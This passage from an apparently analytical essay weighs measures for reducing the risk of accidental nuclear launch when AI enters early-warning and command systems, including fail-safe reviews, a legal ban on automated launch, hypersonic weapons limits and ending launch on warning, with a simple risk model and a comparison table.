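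Similar reviews have a discouraging record, however. The US government knew about the Patriot's misclassification problem and the faults in its target database years before either contributed to deaths, but fixed neither. A fail-safe review would be much more useful if the reviewers could set a deadline for repairs or take a system out of service until it was repaired.

According to Lin's fifth principle, AI could help screen the people who handle nuclear weapons. The US armed forces already monitor them for problems such as heavy drinking, debt and security violations. Software could sort the information as it arrives and flag concerns for a person to review. It could also confirm someone's identity from the way they walk. This screening might catch an unreliable launch officer, but it would not catch an unreliable president, because presidents do not go through it.

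### Regulating hypersonic weapons first

Writing in AI Frontiers, Singer calls efforts to keep AI away from nuclear weapons "purely symbolic" and proposes regulating hypersonic weapons first, since they already exist and leave less time to decide. Singer also wants political and military leaders to be better educated about AI, and ways to improve defences to make arms races less tempting.

Lin's point about verification strengthens this proposal, though he does not make the connection. Satellites can observe missile tests, so a limit on hypersonic missiles would be easier to monitor than a limit on software. A missile limit would also help whether or not a government used AI in its command system, because shorter warning times make both human and machine errors harder to catch.

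But a deal would be hard to reach. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, New START, expired earlier in 2026. If O'Brien is right that Russia built most of its new weapons to get past American missile defences, it would probably want limits on those defences in return. Those limits could conflict with Singer's wish to improve defences, if that includes missile defence. A ban on hypersonic weapons would not restore half an hour of warning in every case, because submarines could still fire missiles from close to a coast. The proposal is worth pursuing, but it seems unfair to call the alternatives symbolic, because a country can give up launch on warning or order a fail-safe review without waiting for Russia.

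### Comparing the measures

The earlier model can help to compare these remedies if it also includes *r*, the chance that someone has removed the human check. The risk in a given situation is then

r·e + (1 − r)·[e·m + (1 − e)·h]

Suppose again that *e* is 1%, *m* is 30%, *h* is 0.1% and *r* is 10%. The risk is then about 0.46%. Halving *e* reduces it to 0.27%, halving *m* to 0.32%, halving *h* to 0.41% and halving *r* to 0.43%. With these numbers, a more reliable machine helps most because it reduces the risk with or without a human check. But if *h* is 1%, the risk is 1.26%, and halving *h* reduces it to 0.82%, while halving *e* reduces it only to 1.08%. Nobody has measured these rates for nuclear forces, so it is hard to justify confidence that one kind of remedy is best.

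The table gives the likely direction of each measure's effect. A dash means no clear effect.

| Measure | e | m | h | Chance that oversight is removed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ban on automated launch | – | – | – | Lower | Retaliation is less certain if the leaders are dead |
| Training and enough staff | – | Lower | Lower | – | Continuing expense, since skills fade |
| Accountable commanders | – | Lower | Lower | Lower | People may hide mistakes |
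| Testing and reliability thresholds | Lower | May rise | – | May rise | Delay, and false confidence after a pass |
| Keeping AI out of warning assessments | Either way | Lower | – | Lower | Slower analysis and some missed sensor faults |
| Automated firebreaks | Lower | – | – | – | An enemy might trigger them |
| Second official's consent for first use | – | – | Lower | – | Slower decisions and possible obstruction |
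| No launch on warning | – | Lower | Lower | May rise | Possible loss of land-based missiles |
| Fail-safe reviews | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower | Expense, and officials may ignore the findings |
| Limits on hypersonic weapons | – | Lower | Lower | Lower | Rivals have to agree |

### Where the recommendations conflict

A warning system that passes demanding tests will raise fewer false alarms, so its operators will get less practice in doubting it, and a future government could cite its success as a reason to remove them. Supporters of the system view would still want the better machine, and they are probably right when the improvement is large. But commanders would then need to run exercises in which the machine is wrong, or *m* will rise as *e* falls.

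A rule that requires human control may still leave a bad decision-maker in charge. Section 1638 calls for people to carry out the president's decisions but does not change the president's power to make them alone. This looks like a sound limit on machines from the human-decision view, but for someone worried about poor judgement, it leaves one of the largest risks in place. Shared authority for first use would reduce that risk and could be combined with the ban on automated launch.

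The most awkward conflict concerns launch on warning. Leaders who give it up can wait for proof of an attack, but they may then worry that the first explosions will kill them before they can respond. Perimeter was supposed to solve this problem. A country that stops planning to launch on warning, without making sure its forces and communications can survive, could therefore be more tempted to automate retaliation. Submarines and a clear line of succession would reduce that temptation. So would giving some submarine officers authority to fire if the government has been destroyed, but that would restore the kind of delegated authority that American presidents spent decades taking back.

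Faster analysis can cause a similar problem. If AI sorts the sensor data in one minute instead of five, a president could use the four minutes saved to think, or commanders could use them to plan a faster response, as they used Maven's speed to strike more targets in Iran. Supporters of AI in early warning tend to assume that leaders will get the extra time. A government could make this more likely by setting a minimum period for discussion before any launch, though it would have to be sure its forces could survive the wait.

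### Where all three positions agree

No supporter of any of the three positions has a good reason to let software launch a nuclear weapon in response to a warning. On the human-decision view, this is reckless delegation. On the system view, it means trusting a machine that nobody can test in real conditions. According to the poor-judgement reply, a government that thinks it can manage the danger may also be wrong. A legal ban is therefore worth having even if most leaders would never want such a system, because they would lose little and it might restrain a leader who does want one.

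All three also support giving people more time and better evidence. A careful officer can use an extra ten minutes to check a warning, and a frightened one may calm down. A faulty machine may even correct itself, as the Patriot's computer probably would have done in the Tornado's case. All three therefore give reasons to favor survivable forces and an end to launch on warning, despite the military disadvantages.

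Fail-safe reviews have similarly broad support, and they could begin with a fairly simple test. Reviewers could feed a false attack into a copy of the warning system, without telling the officers taking part, and see whether any of them notice that it is false. They should repeat the test with the AI's summary on one screen and the original satellite and radar data on another. If officers catch the error only when they can see the original data, the government should keep the second screen.
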